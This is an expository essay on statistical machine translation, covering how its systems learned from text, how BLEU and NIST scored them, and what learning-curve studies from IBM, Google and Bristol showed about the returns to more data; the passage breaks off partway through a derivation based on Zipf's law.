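# What statistical machine translation shows about the returns to more data

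## How statistical translation learned from text and how its quality was measured

Statistical machine translation is a family of methods for building translation programs from existing translations rather than written rules of grammar. A computer counts how words and phrases correspond across large collections of these translations, and the program then picks the output that those counts make most probable. Researchers at IBM developed the approach in the late 1980s. Statistical systems were winning the field's public competitions by the mid-2000s and led until neural networks overtook them around 2016.

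Statistical translation systems learned from text, so their builders had a practical reason to ask how much a system improves when it has more text. For about 25 years they measured the improvement, extrapolated from their measurements and argued over the results. The builders of large language models, the programs behind today's chatbots, now ask the same question, and they may run out of human writing to train on.

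### One formula, two kinds of text

Warren Weaver suggested a statistical attack on translation in 1949, and researchers soon dropped the idea. Brown, Cocke and colleagues (1990), in *A Statistical Approach to Machine Translation*, put the failure down to weak computers and a dearth of machine-readable text, and thought both obstacles had gone. Given a French sentence f, they wanted the English sentence e with the highest probability P(e | f). Bayes' theorem rewrites that as

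P(e | f) = P(e) × P(f | e) / P(f)

and since P(f) is the same for every candidate e, the program only has to find the e that maximises P(e) × P(f | e).

The first factor, the language model, measures how likely e is as a piece of English, regardless of the French. The second, the translation model, measures how likely a translator who started from e would be to write f. This seems to reverse the program's task, which is to translate from French into English. Frederick Jelinek, who headed the IBM group, explained in his award lecture, *The Dawn of Statistical ASR and MT* (2009), that the formula works as if the speaker had thought in English and the machine had to recover the thought. He also pointed out that the group had used the same formula for speech recognition, with a sound recording in place of the French.

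Splitting the task between two models lets each be crude. Roughly, the translation model supplies English words and the language model puts them in order. Brown and colleagues tested the ordering separately by having a language model reassemble English sentences from their scrambled words. Of 38 sentences with fewer than 11 words, it restored 24 exactly and kept the meaning of 8 more.

That language model was a trigram model, which estimates the probability of each word from the two words before it:

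P(w₃ | w₁, w₂) = count(w₁ w₂ w₃) / count(w₁ w₂)

Models of this kind are called n-gram models, and longer versions use the three or four preceding words. The formula gives a probability of zero to any sequence missing from the training text, even if it is good English, so builders "smooth" the estimates by mixing in counts of shorter sequences. More training text means fewer missing sequences and less need for smoothing.

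The two factors also need different kinds of text. A language model needs only monolingual text, which is text in one language. The translation model needs parallel text, in which each sentence is paired with its translation, and that exists only where somebody had a reason to translate. In a tutorial titled *Statistical Machine Translation*, Franz Josef Och of Google (2005) counted over 150 million words of ready-to-use parallel text for Arabic and English and over 200 million for Chinese and English. He put the monolingual text on the web at far more than 200 billion words, about a thousand times as much. An English language model can also be used for translation into English from any language, while every language pair needs its own parallel text.

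### Estimating word translations from co-occurrence

Parallel text does not come with labels showing which word translates which. Knight and Koehn, in *What's New in Statistical Machine Translation*, a tutorial from the early 2000s, show how to get round this with a corpus of three sentence pairs:

- la maison / the house
- la maison bleue / the blue house
- la fleur / the flower

Counting how often words occur together identifies some translations but not others. "La" occurs with "the" in all three pairs, which is a good hint that one translates the other. But "maison" occurs twice with "house" and twice with "the", so these counts alone can't determine which one it translates.

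The expectation–maximisation algorithm (EM) breaks the tie by repeatedly revising its estimates. In the first round, it splits one count for each French word evenly among the English words in its pair, so "la" in the first pair adds half a count to "the" and half to "house". EM then adds up the fractions and divides by each English word's total to get its first estimates. P(la | the) is 0.44, while P(maison | house) and P(la | house) are both 0.42. In the second round, EM splits the counts again in proportion to those estimates. More of the count for "la" in the first pair now goes to "the" than to "house", so "maison" makes up a larger share of the total for "house". P(maison | house) rises to 0.48 and P(la | house) falls to 0.39. P(fleur | flower) rises from 0.50 to 0.59, although "fleur" occurs only once in the corpus. Further rounds move the estimates in the same directions.

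Och's tutorial has a German corpus of the same size in which this fails for two words. "Das" and "ist" occur in all three sentences, and "the" and "is" occur in all three translations, so running more rounds can't show which goes with which. A fourth sentence pair containing "das" but not "ist" would show which is which, but one containing both words would only add to the counts.

IBM's full models added probabilities for how many French words an English word produces and for how far words move. In their first pilot experiment, Brown and colleagues estimated 81 million parameters from 40,000 sentence pairs of the Canadian parliamentary record. In the second, they used 117,000 pairs, restricted to a vocabulary of 1,000 English words, and translated 73 new French sentences. Four of the translations matched the official ones exactly, and the researchers judged 48% reasonable. They had trained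 the translation model on only about 1% of the parallel text they held, and the first improvement they listed was to estimate its parameters from more data.

### From words to phrases

Those models allowed one English word to produce several French words, but they did not allow several English words to jointly produce one foreign word. Knight and Koehn illustrate the resulting error with the German sentence "Zeitmangel erschwert das Problem" (lack of time makes the problem more difficult), which a word-based system translated as "Time makes the problem."

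Phrase-based systems fixed this by storing whole sequences of words. A "phrase" here is any run of words, even one that isn't a grammatical unit. The builder first uses the IBM models to align the words in each sentence pair, then collects every pair of sequences whose words align only with each other. From "Maria no daba una bofetada a la bruja verde" and "Mary did not slap the green witch", Knight and Koehn extract 17 phrase pairs, from (verde, green) and (daba una bofetada, slap) up to the complete sentences. The probability of each pair is the number of times the two phrases occur as a pair, divided by the number of times the English phrase occurs in any pair.

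To translate, the program cuts the input into stored phrases, looks up their translations, tries different orders and keeps the best-scoring result. IBM had simply multiplied the models' probabilities to get the score, but later systems gave each model an adjustable weight. A long phrase includes its own word order and idiom, but any particular long phrase is rare, so a phrase-based system could keep improving with new parallel text well after it had a translation for every common word.

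### Scoring translations with BLEU

Measuring the benefit of more text takes a score that is cheap enough to compute after every change. From 2002 that was BLEU, which compares a system's output with one or more human reference translations. Let p₁ be the fraction of single words in the output that also appear in a reference, p₂ the fraction of two-word sequences, and so on up to p₄. No part of a reference counts twice, which stops a system from scoring well by repeating "the". Then

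BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4), with BP = exp(min(1 − r/c, 0))

where c is the length of the output and r the length of the reference. BP, the brevity penalty, is 1 unless the output is too short. Researchers usually multiply the result by 100.

Och's tutorial supplies an example. The output is "japan is still the biggest trading partner", and the references are:

- japan remained the biggest trading partner
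- japan is still the largest trade partner
- japan still remains the number one trade partner

All seven words of the output and all six of its two-word sequences appear in some reference. So do four of its five three-word sequences (all but "still the biggest") and two of its four four-word sequences. The output is as long as the second reference, so there is no length penalty, and the score is (1 × 1 × 0.8 × 0.5)^(1/4) = 0.795, or 79.5.

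Without the first reference, the same seven words score 43.5, so BLEU scores from tests with different numbers of references are not comparable. Och warns that scores from different language pairs, and from different test sets in general, are not comparable either. A score of 100 is also not a realistic ceiling. Och estimated that human translators would score about 63 on the 2005 Arabic–English news test, where the best research system scored 51, and about 55 on the Chinese–English test, where the best system scored 35.

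BLEU is unreliable on single sentences. Och's other two sample outputs, the clumsy "japan will continue to be partner big" and the irrelevant "ukraine won 2:1 against poland", both score zero because neither shares a two-word sequence with any reference. Such distortions average out over a large test set, but slowly. By Och's rule of thumb, a difference on a 20,000-word test must be about one point to be statistically significant. Google gained only about half a point from doubling its language-model text, so on a test of that size one doubling is weak evidence that more data helps, and the case has to rest on several successive doublings.

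BLEU scores sometimes contradict human judgments. In the lecture series *Data Intensive Linguistics*, Koehn (2006) describes a comparison of three systems. Systran, a commercial program built on hand-written rules, had the lowest BLEU score, but human judges rated it highly. The other two systems were statistical, and the one trained on less data did worse on both BLEU and human ratings. BLEU is therefore safer for comparing versions of one system than for comparing systems of different kinds. Most measurements of the value of data compare versions of one system.

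### Terms for the returns to data

A learning curve plots a system's quality against the amount of its training data. The gain per doubling is the rise in score when the data double and everything else stays the same. If this gain is constant, the curve is a straight line when the amount of data is plotted on a logarithmic axis, and achieving the same gain ten times requires 1,024 times as much text. Knight and Koehn report such lines for phrase-based systems trained on 10,000 to 320,000 sentence pairs, and in his lecture Koehn puts the slope at about one BLEU point per doubling.

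Under a power law, by contrast, error falls as a fixed power of the amount of data, N: error = c × N^(−α). Each doubling of the data removes the same fraction of the remaining error, about 7% if α is 0.1, so each improvement is smaller than the last. Error can keep falling this way indefinitely, whereas a constant gain per doubling must eventually stop on a scale that ends at 100.

Under Zipf's law, a word's frequency is roughly inversely proportional to its frequency rank, so the hundredth most common word appears about a hundredth as often as the most common. Most distinct words are therefore rare, and another million words of text consists largely of words already in the training data.

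In-domain text has the same subject and style as the text to be translated. Training on other text can produce wrong translations. In IBM's first pilot, the program estimated a probability of 0.99 that the French for "hear" is "bravo", because English-speaking members of the Canadian parliament shout "Hear, hear!" where French-speaking members shout "Bravo!" This translation works for parliamentary debates but is wrong in nearly all other text.

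Translationese is the set of features that distinguish translated text from text originally written in the same language. It appears in parallel text because at least one side is normally a translation.

### Where the belief in more data came from

The demand for more text began in speech recognition. *signal symbol measure model*, a history project at the Max Planck Institute for the History of Science, treats "There's no data like more data" as the mandate under which IBM's speech group turned from linguistics to statistics, starting in 1972. It is less clear who first said it and when. *The DARPA SUR Program*, a timeline on the teaching website KubeDojo, attributes it to Robert Mercer of the IBM group, at Arden House in 1985, but this is weak evidence for the date. Mercer certainly used the phrase in a talk with Peter Brown, an IBM colleague, at a workshop two decades after both had left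 the field.

In that talk, Brown and Mercer (2013, *Twenty Years of Bitext*) recalled how little text there was at first. The group had typists key in about a million words of children's books, then found a million and a half words of laser patents with a suitably small vocabulary. Later it got 20 million words of Associated Press news, 60 million from a publisher of Braille books, and about 100 million words of depositions that key-punch operators had typed up for an antitrust case against IBM. Apart from the children's books, all of this text had been produced for other purposes.

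The first large parallel text was the proceedings of the Canadian parliament, known as Hansards, which the law requires in both French and English. John Cocke, an IBM computer scientist, heard about the computer-readable version from a stranger on a plane. IBM obtained about 100 million words of the English text and the corresponding French, and extracted some three million sentence pairs by matching sentence lengths. When an audience member asked in 2013 why a speech group had taken up translation, Mercer answered, "Probably because of the Hansards data."

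An anonymous reviewer of the group's first translation paper wrote in 1988 that "the crude force of computers is not science". But the group never thought that counting was enough. Brown told the workshop that a brute-force model of 20-word sequences would not work well even with billions of documents, and that the group had spent the early 1990s on methods for getting more out of limited data. One of those methods was to build language models on decision trees. Jelinek recalled that these models did improve on plain trigrams, but that the added complexity no longer seemed worth it once the internet supplied enormous amounts of text. Philip Resnik, who chaired the discussion in 2013, called it "awfully depressing" to spend a year on a research idea and then get a bigger BLEU gain from doubling the language model's training data.

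In the speech-recognition paper *There's No Data Like More Data*, Moore added a question to the slogan: "but when will enough be enough?" In *Scaling to Very Very Large Corpora for Natural Language Disambiguation*, the Microsoft researchers Banko and Brill (2001) looked for the point where data would be enough in a task much simpler than translation, choosing between words that writers confuse, such as "then" and "than" or "weather" and "whether". They observed that the field was still comparing its methods on a million words or less, while hundreds of billions of words were online.

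*Mitigating the Paucity-of-Data Problem*, a companion paper by Banko and Brill, gives the details. They first drew the usual learning curve, up to a million words, and it seemed to be levelling off. They then trained five standard learning methods on up to a billion words (one method could handle only 100 million) and plotted accuracy with the amount of data on a logarithmic axis. The curves kept rising in nearly straight lines. The apparent plateau was partly due to the choice of axis, because a constant gain per doubling of data always looks like flattening on a linear data axis.

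The worst method trained on about 20 million words beat the best method trained on one million. The simplest of the five methods, which did little more than look up the neighbouring words in a table of counts, was among the best at a million words and the worst at a billion, so the experiment does not show that simple methods win once there is enough data, as people often conclude. The method that had been worst at a million words improved a great deal with more data. How the methods ranked on a small corpus was therefore a poor guide to how they ranked on a large one.

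Banko and Brill also examined a sample of the errors that one method still made after training on a billion words. They attributed 57% to sparse data, which more text might fix. Another 42% came from contexts where the neighbouring words do not determine the right choice, and more text would not help there without a different kind of model. Nobody had to label the training data for their task, because any well-edited page already contains the right answers. Text for a language model needs no labelling either, but parallel text has to be translated by someone first.

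## Google's trillion-word language models and the gain per doubling

Banko and Brill stopped at a billion words, on a task much easier than translation. Four years later, Google had the text and the computers to go further, and Och extended the learning curve of a translation system's language model to 18 billion words. In his 2005 tutorial, he answered "MORE" to the question of how much monolingual text such a model needs.

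### Och's curve and his forecast

Och varied the amount of news text used to train the English language model in an Arabic–English system, doubling it repeatedly from 75 million words to 18 billion. BLEU rose by about half a point with each doubling, so 240 times as much text raised the score by roughly four points. The score rose again when he added a language model trained on 219 billion words of general web text.

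Och put the gain from doubling the parallel text at 2.5 points, five times the gain from doubling the news text. A language model can only help select from the translations already in the phrase table, and new parallel text adds translations to the table. But Och had only about 150 million words of parallel text for Arabic and English.

From these two rates Och made a forecast. With four times as much of both kinds of text, he expected the score to rise from 53 to 59. Quadrupling is two doublings, so the sum is

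53 + (2 × 2.5) + (2 × 0.5) = 59

Four times the parallel text would be 600 million words. For four times the monolingual text he wrote 150 billion words, but his chart shows 18 billion, which would make it 72 billion.

Och's estimate for human translators on the 2005 Arabic–English test was 63, which leaves a gap of ten points from 53. If his rates held all the way, there would be three ways to close it:

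- With news text alone, it would take 20 doublings, or about a million times as much text. That is some 19 quadrillion words, roughly 90,000 times the 200 billion that Och gave as a floor for the size of the web.
- With parallel text alone, it would take four doublings, or 2.4 billion words.
- With both together, it would take ten times as much of each, or 1.5 billion words of parallel text and 180 billion words of news.

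So a steady gain per doubling could not have brought the system to the human score through news text alone. Most of the improvement had to come from parallel text, and by 2010 some researchers were saying that the usable supply was running out.

The forecast is less certain than it looks. Five of its six points come from the gain per doubling of parallel text, which Och stated without a curve to support it. Koehn's figure for phrase-based systems was about one point per doubling, which would lower the forecast to 56. Adding the gains from the two kinds of text also assumes that they fix different errors. Och labelled his curve only "NIST test data", after the US standards agency that ran the yearly evaluations, so the 53 and the 63 may come from different years' tests. He also warned that machine output already scored above the human estimate on some tests while still reading worse, so a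 system that reached 63 would not necessarily translate as well as a person.

Nobody can now say whether Och was right. NIST (2006) moved to another evaluation the next year, and there seems to be no later score on his test from a system that used the same methods with four times the text.

### Two trillion words and a cruder formula

In *Large Language Models in Machine Translation*, Brants, Popat, Och and two colleagues (2007) trained Google's language models on up to about two trillion tokens. (A token is a word, a punctuation mark or a marker for the start or end of a sentence.) At this size, they could count the word sequences but could not manage the smoothing.

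The usual smoothing method was Kneser–Ney. It moves a little probability from word sequences that appear in the training text to sequences that don't, calculating the amount separately for each context. When it falls back on shorter sequences, it counts how many different words come before a word, instead of how often the word occurs. "Francisco" may be a common word, but it nearly always follows "San", so it should not get a high probability after other words. These calculations take several passes over the data. Google needed 400 machines for two days to build a Kneser–Ney model from 31 billion words.

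For the larger models Brants and colleagues used a much simpler rule, which they named Stupid Backoff. For sequences of three words it is

S(w₃ | w₁ w₂) = count(w₁ w₂ w₃) / count(w₁ w₂), if the training text contains w₁ w₂ w₃

S(w₃ | w₁ w₂) = 0.4 × S(w₃ | w₂), if it does not

The same rule applies at two words, and a single word's score is its count divided by N, the size of the training text. Google's models started from five words.

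The 2008 patent application of the same title has a toy corpus that is useful for trying this out. Its three lines are "a rose", "is a rose" and "a rose is a rose". Without the sentence markers, the corpus has ten words, with "a" and "rose" appearing four times each and "is" twice.

- "Is" after "a rose": the corpus contains "a rose" four times and "a rose is" once, so the score is 1/4 = 0.25.
- "Is" after "the rose": the corpus doesn't contain "the rose is", so the program drops "the" and looks up "rose is". That occurs once for four occurrences of "rose", and the score is 0.4 × 1/4 = 0.1.
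- "Is" after "is a": neither "is a is" nor "a is" occurs, so the program pays the penalty twice and ends at the single word. The score is 0.4 × 0.4 × 2/10 = 0.032.

These scores are not probabilities, because they can add up to more than 1. After "is a", for example, "rose" scores 1, "a" scores 0.064 and "is" scores 0.032. A translation program can still use them, because it only compares candidate sentences with each other and gives the language model an adjustable weight.

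Google's method needs only one division per score and no pass over the rest of the data. The patent application describes how to spread the job over many machines. Each machine counts the sequences in its own share of the text. The program then regroups the counts so that sequences with the same first two words are on the same machine, which puts both numbers for the division in one place. Every machine also gets a copy of the single-word counts, since that table is small. The application allows for penalties that vary with the length of the sequence, but the simplest version uses a flat 0.4.

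An example in lecture slides by Heafield (2011), *Language Modeling*, shows what the flat penalty loses. A model with ordinary smoothing has to score "of" after "iran is" without having seen either "iran is of" or "is of". It multiplies the score by about 0.4 for the first step back and by about 0.04 for the second (−0.4 and −1.4 on the usual base-10 logarithmic scale). The second penalty is harsher because "is" is so common that if "of" could follow it, the model would probably have seen it do so. With two flat penalties of 0.4 and the same starting value for "of", the bad sequence would score ten times as high.

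Still, Brants and colleagues found that Stupid Backoff came close to Kneser–Ney as the training text grew. More text leaves fewer sequences missing from the table, so the program uses the penalty less often.

Earlier work on language models found a similar but weaker effect. Joshua Goodman's *A Bit of Progress in Language Modeling* (2001) combined many refinements and measured how much they lowered perplexity, which is roughly the number of words a model is choosing between at each point. The refinements cut perplexity by 50% when the training text was 100,000 words, and by 41% when it was 284 million words. Their advantage shrank by less than a fifth while the text grew 2,840-fold, which gives little reason to give up on better models.

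Google itself may have stopped at two trillion words. According to Educating Silicon's *how much llm training data is there in the limit* (2024), the company was still using an n-gram model with a training set of that size in 2013. This source is a blog post, so the evidence is weak. If it is right, Google had either decided that another doubling of web text wasn't worth the effort or found better uses for its machines.

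### The general claim, and an objection from Zipf's law

By then Google's researchers had turned the experience into a general argument. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data*, Pereira (2009) summarized an article of the same name that he had written with Alon Halevy and Peter Norvig, also of Google. He wrote that researchers should stop acting as if their goal were to write "extremely elegant theories", and should accept complexity and rely on data. Translation was a good example, since Och had pointed out in 2005 that the best systems used no parser, no part-of-speech tagger and no explicit model of meaning.

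The article annoyed people, and a blog post about the reaction, The Noisy Channel's *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data*, quotes one critic who objected to its setting statistics against structure. The critic noted that Google's search engine depended on links, which are structure that people had put into web pages by hand. Norvig replied in the comments that the authors had nothing against structured data, but that when hundreds of millions of people are producing some kind of data, it is probably better to use that noisy data than to have a few researchers produce a perfect set.

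A commenter called Jeremy raised a more serious problem with one of the article's examples, a program that removes an object from a photograph and fills the hole using millions of other photographs. He assumed the program needed millions of pictures of the same place, which might exist for the Eiffel Tower. But by Zipf's law, he argued, for every place with millions of pictures there are millions of places with only a couple, so the method would fail almost everywhere.

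Norvig answered that Jeremy had misread the example. The program can remove a car from a street scene without another picture of that car or that street, because it generalises from other streets. Jeremy accepted the point and moved on to recommendation systems, where he thought popular items would still crowd out rare ones. Norvig thought users could reach the rare items by asking more specific questions, and agreed that the field should have better solutions for users who can't.

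The objection applies more strongly to translation than to photographs, because an n-gram model barely generalises. If a five-word sequence wasn't in its training data, the model can only drop a word and look up the shorter sequence. Having counted "the red car stopped" many times doesn't help it estimate the probability of "the red lorry stopped". Most sequences are also rare. Och's model, built from more than 200 billion words, contained 45.6 billion different five-word sequences, and two thirds of the entries in its tables had occurred only once. Removing the rare entries made the translations slightly worse, so even single occurrences were of some use.

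### What other groups gained from web text

Google had released counts from a trillion tokens in 2006, but other groups couldn't do much with them for translation. As Buck, Heafield and van Ooyen later explained, Google had left out every sequence that occurred fewer than 40 times, and Kneser–Ney smoothing needs counts for rare sequences. Google also hadn't removed duplicate text, so phrases from boilerplate such as copyright notices had inflated counts. Microsoft offered a web service for looking up probabilities, but one early translation experiment sent it so many queries that the service went down several times.

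In 2013 Heafield, Pouzyrevsky and colleagues, in *Scalable Modified Kneser-Ney Language Model Estimation*, made the careful method, Kneser–Ney smoothing, practical for very large datasets. Their program keeps the counts on disk and sorts them between passes, so the numbers needed for each calculation are next to each other and little has to stay in memory. One machine built a full Kneser–Ney model from 126 billion tokens of web text in 2.8 days. The model was still awkward to use, since it took up 643 GB after compression and had to run on a machine with a terabyte of memory.

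They added it to the University of Edinburgh's phrase-based system, whose language model already had 7 billion tokens of English. This was 19 times as much text, or a little over four doublings. BLEU rose by 0.8 for translation into English from each of Czech, French and Spanish, which is about 0.2 points per doubling. At Och's rate for news text, the total gain would have been about two points.

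A year later, in *N-gram Counts and Language Models from the Common Crawl*, Buck, Heafield and van Ooyen scaled up to 975 billion tokens of English from a public web crawl. Removing duplicate lines had already cut the English data by about 80%. The line "Add to" alone had appeared 1.4 billion times.

The reported gains ranged from 0.5 to 1.4 BLEU, but only the Hindi–English system, which gained 0.9, used the trillion-word English model. A language model has to be in the language that the system translates into, and the other four systems translated out of English. The German model had 52 billion tokens and gained 0.5 points, the Russian one had 21 billion and gained 1.2, and the Czech one had 6 billion and gained 0.6. The largest gain, 1.4, was for translation into Hindi, where the system had been weakest to begin with.

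For English–Spanish, Buck and colleagues also measured a learning curve, by adding larger and larger samples of Spanish web text:

| Lines of web text added | BLEU, 2012 test | BLEU, 2013 test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.8 | 30.9 |
| 50 million | 36.3 | 31.5 |
| 100 million | 36.5 | 31.5 |
| 200 million | 36.6 | 31.8 |
| 400 million | 37.0 | 31.8 |
| 800 million | 37.3 | 31.8 |
| 1.3 billion | 37.7 | 32.0 |

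The first 50 million lines added half a point or a little more. After that, 26 times as much text added 1.4 points on the 2012 test and only 0.5 on the 2013 test, or about 0.3 and 0.1 points per doubling. Buck and colleagues cautioned that the crawl might contain some test sentences, which would inflate the scores. The 2012 test had had more time to be copied across the web, which may partly explain its steeper curve.

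These rates are all below Och's 0.5 for news. One would expect them to be lower, because the tests consisted of news articles and most of the web is not news. The exact ratio means little, since the tests and language pairs differ.

In the same paper, the web model had a perplexity of 59 on English news, against 94 for a combination of much smaller and cleaner collections. In French, where there were only 49 billion tokens of web text, the cleaner collections did better, with 62 against 66. Enough web text could make up for being less relevant to news, but there wasn't enough of it in French.

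### Counting without a length limit

Neural networks had replaced n-gram models by the time anyone counted n-grams on a larger scale. *Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) indexed 5 trillion tokens and dropped the five-word limit. Its model finds the longest stretch of immediately preceding text that occurs anywhere in the corpus and predicts the next token from what followed it there.

A table of all such sequences would be impossibly large, with at least 2 quadrillion entries, so they used a suffix array. This is a list of every position in the corpus, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there. For "a rose is a rose" the sorted list is:

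- a rose
- a rose is a rose
- is a rose
- rose
- rose is a rose

All the entries that start with "a rose" are in one block, so the program only has to find the first and last of them to get the count, 2. It can do this for a sequence of any length, and a count on a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens takes less than 20 milliseconds on average.

Liu and colleagues tested the unlimited model's predictions using a smaller corpus of 360 billion tokens, after removing documents that overlapped heavily with the test texts. They counted a prediction as correct if the model gave the actual next token a probability above one half. An ordinary five-word model got 29% of tokens right, and the unlimited model got 47%. When the unlimited model matched at least 15 preceding tokens, it was right more than 75% of the time.

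Both models used the same text, so the improvement from 29% to 47% came from a better way of using it. Some of that improvement is less impressive than it sounds, because tokens are often pieces of words and the model was good at finishing long words, stock phrases and names that had already begun. It was not very good at predicting the first token of a name, which depends on a fact. Long matches can also be quotations or copied passages that the filter missed.

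Combining predictions from the counts with those of neural models lowered the neural models' perplexity by up to 73%, and even a model with 70 billion parameters improved. On its own, though, the unlimited model gives zero probability to any continuation that never follows its longest match in the data. Liu and colleagues therefore didn't compute a perplexity for it alone, since a single such continuation would have made the figure infinite.

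## The 2008 Bristol study that predicted a performance wall

Och and his colleagues at Google measured how much a translation system improved with more text. They left open whether a phrase-based system could ever translate well, however much text it had. Turchi, De Bie and Cristianini, at the University of Bristol, treated this as a problem in learning theory in *Learning Performance of a Machine Translation System* (2008). A system can fall short because its design cannot represent good translations, or because it has too little training data to find them. The researchers tried to measure these two shortfalls separately. They concluded that translation had reached a "performance wall", and that more text of the same kind was unlikely to improve it much.

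### The systems and the NIST score

Turchi and colleagues used Moses, an open-source phrase-based system, and 1,259,914 Spanish–English sentence pairs from the proceedings of the European Parliament. They chose 20 sample sizes, from 5% of the pairs to 100%, and drew ten random samples of each size. Training a separate system on each of the 200 samples took several weeks on a computer cluster. Each system stored phrases of up to seven words and had a trigram language model built from the same sample, with no extra English text. Doubling the sample therefore doubled the training data for both the phrases and the language model.

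They scored the translations with the NIST score, a variant of BLEU that Doddington (2002) introduced in *Automatic Evaluation of Machine Translation Quality Using N-gram Co-Occurrence Statistics*. BLEU gives the same credit for every matching word sequence of a given length. The NIST score gives more credit for sequences that are harder to guess, using the weight

Info(w₁ … wₙ) = log₂ [count(w₁ … wₙ₋₁) / count(w₁ … wₙ)]

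where the counts come from the reference translations. For a single word, the upper count is the total number of words. Suppose the references have 65,536 words. A word that occurs 4,096 times is then worth log₂ 16 = 4, and a word that occurs once is worth 16. If "European" occurs 64 times and "European Parliament" 32 times, matching the pair earns only 1 more, because "Parliament" is easy to guess after "European".

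For each length from one word to five, the program adds up the weights of the matching sequences and divides by the number of sequences of that length in the output. The NIST score is the sum of the five results, reduced if the output is too short. BLEU multiplies its fractions, so a bad result on four-word sequences lowers BLEU more than NIST. NIST also has a smaller penalty for outputs that are slightly too short. An output that is 5% too short loses about 1% of its NIST score and 5% of its BLEU score.

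The NIST score has no fixed maximum, so Turchi and colleagues found the ceiling for their test by scoring the reference translations against themselves, which gave about 15. They labelled this "Human Translation", but a second human translator would not have chosen exactly the same words and so would have scored lower. They did not report how much lower.

### Slow growth on new sentences

On 2,000 new sentences from the same proceedings, the score rose quickly at first and then slowly, ending at about 7.5. The chart's axis runs from 6.8 to 7.6, so 20 times as much text, or 4.3 doublings, added at most 0.8, which is less than 0.2 per doubling. Turchi and colleagues thought the score was growing even more slowly than a power law, which they would not have expected from standard learning theory.

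Some of this slowness came from sampling with replacement, which meant that the same sentence pair could be drawn more than once and that larger samples contained more repeats. A sample as large as the whole corpus contains only about 63% of the different pairs in the corpus, and a sample half that size contains about 39%. The last doubling therefore increased the number of different pairs by only about 60%, which makes the end of the curve look flatter than it should.

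Turchi and colleagues acknowledged the effect in *Learning to Translate*, a 2009 slide deck, and reported a new experiment that avoided it. They split the corpus randomly into 20 blocks and added one block at a time, repeating this for five different splits. This time they plotted BLEU against the logarithm of the amount of data, and could not rule out a straight line. They called the curve "logarithm at best", meaning that the gain from each doubling of the data was constant or shrinking.

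### Much better results on sentences already seen

To test the design of the system apart from its data, Turchi and colleagues also had it translate sentences from its own training text. The score rose from about 7.5 to about 11. Most of the test sentences had more than 20 words and the system stored no phrase longer than seven, so it still had to choose phrases and put them together rather than look up the answers. Turchi and colleagues concluded that the phrase-based design could represent much better translations than the system was producing, but that its tables lacked the right entries.

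The score of 11 probably overstates how good the design is, because the tables contained pieces of the same translations that the researchers then used as references, including wordings that another translator would not have chosen. In an experiment reported in the 2009 slides, Turchi and colleagues trained on half the corpus and varied the maximum phrase length from one word to ten. Phrases longer than four words brought no significant improvement on new sentences, but longer phrases kept helping on sentences from the training text. So part of the gap between 7.5 and 11 seems to come from reusing long phrases from the training text, and more text would not close that part for new sentences.

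In their slides, Turchi and colleagues also estimated how much text it would take to close the whole gap. They extended the straight line for new sentences until it met the curve for known ones, at 10¹⁵ sentence pairs. That is about a billion times the size of their corpus, or three billion years of parliamentary proceedings. They compared this with the indexed web, using an estimate of 27.1 billion pages and assuming ten sentences to a page. This gives 271 billion sentences, nearly 4,000 times too few, even if every one had a translation.

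The figure of 10¹⁵ is imprecise because it extends a trend measured over about four doublings by another 30 doublings. But even if it is a thousand times too high, the web would still not contain enough text. Och's rates implied a similar shortage for news text alone.

### Little harm from noise in the probabilities

More training text makes a system's phrase list longer and the probabilities attached to the phrases more accurate. To find out which matters more, Turchi and colleagues took a system trained on 62,995 sentence pairs and added random noise to its probabilities. At a noise level of 50%, for example, they raised or lowered each probability by a random amount of up to half its value. At 100%, a probability could fall to zero or rise to twice its original value, up to a maximum of 1.

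According to the text of the 2008 paper, 100% noise lowered the NIST score by 10%, but the chart's axis runs only from 6.6 to 6.85, so the largest fall it could show is less than 4%. Either fall is small, and the smaller one would strengthen the argument by Turchi and colleagues, who inferred that most of what the system had learned was in its list of phrases and that better probability estimates would not help much.

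This kind of noise is mild, however, because a translation with a probability of 0.6 will almost always stay ahead of an alternative with 0.01, even after 100% noise. In the 2009 slides, Turchi and colleagues instead swapped the probabilities of different entries. The score fell more steeply, especially when they did this to the translation model. The system therefore worked with inexact probabilities as long as they were roughly right.

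### Four predictions and two ways out

The 2008 paper draws four conclusions, which one can restate as predictions about phrase-based systems:

1. A more flexible model of the same general kind, trained on the same text, will translate little better, because the existing model's design is not what limits it.
2. Getting the missing phrases into the tables will improve translation a great deal, with no other change to the system.
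3. Adding realistic amounts of text from the same source will bring only small improvements.
4. New methods of estimating probabilities from the same text will also bring only small improvements.

Turchi and colleagues blamed a lack of data but expected little from adding more because, they argued, Zipf's law makes a random sample of text a very inefficient way to find missing phrases. They recommended two ways to make the tables grow faster.

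One option was to choose which sentences to have translated. A system could select the sentences for which its confidence was lowest, so that human translators spent no time on phrases it could already translate. This approach, called active learning, needs a reliable way for the system to estimate its confidence. It also needs new theory, because the usual results about learning curves assume that examples arrive at random.

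The other was to add linguistic rules. A program with rules for conjugating Spanish verbs could derive "hablaríamos" (we would speak) from other forms of the verb, even if the word never appeared in the training speeches. Turchi and colleagues suggested using such rules to expand the tables after training or to generate artificial training data from existing data. Back-translation, a later method, also generates artificial training data, but it uses a translation system instead of rules.

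The study included one caveat, that "radically different representations of language" might change both what a system could represent and how much data it needed. A neural network is arguably such a representation, so the later switch to neural translation tests this caveat as much as the four predictions.

A longer study, Turchi (2012), also titled *Learning to Translate*, extended the work to other language pairs and other systems. In all of them, each doubling of the data improved performance by a constant amount. The size of the gain could depend on the data and the estimation method, but according to the study, the general shape of the curve was unlikely to change without major changes to how systems model and learn translation.

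With a constant gain per doubling, the score never stops rising, so the wall is not a literal one. But each further gain of the same size requires twice as much translated text, and roughly twice the training time, since training time grew roughly in proportion to the text in the 2008 experiments.

### Why Zipf's law gives a constant gain per doubling

Turchi and colleagues attributed the wall to Zipf's law, but their 2008 paper doesn't derive the shape of the curve from it. A simple calculation illustrates the connection, though it gives the share of new text made up of phrases the system has already seen, not a BLEU or NIST score.

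Suppose that a language has V different phrases and that the phrase of frequency rank r has probability

p(r) = 1 / (r ln V)

Dividing by ln V makes the probabilities add up to about 1, because 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/V is roughly ln V.

In a training text of N phrases, the phrase of rank r should occur about N × p(r) times. The text will probably contain those phrases for which this number is at least 1, which means every rank up to

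R = N / ln V

The share of running text that these phrases cover is the sum of their probabilities:

coverage ≈ (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/R) / ln V ≈ ln R / ln V = ln(N / ln V) / ln V

Doubling N adds ln 2 to the numerator, whatever N was before, so

gain per doubling = ln 2 / ln V

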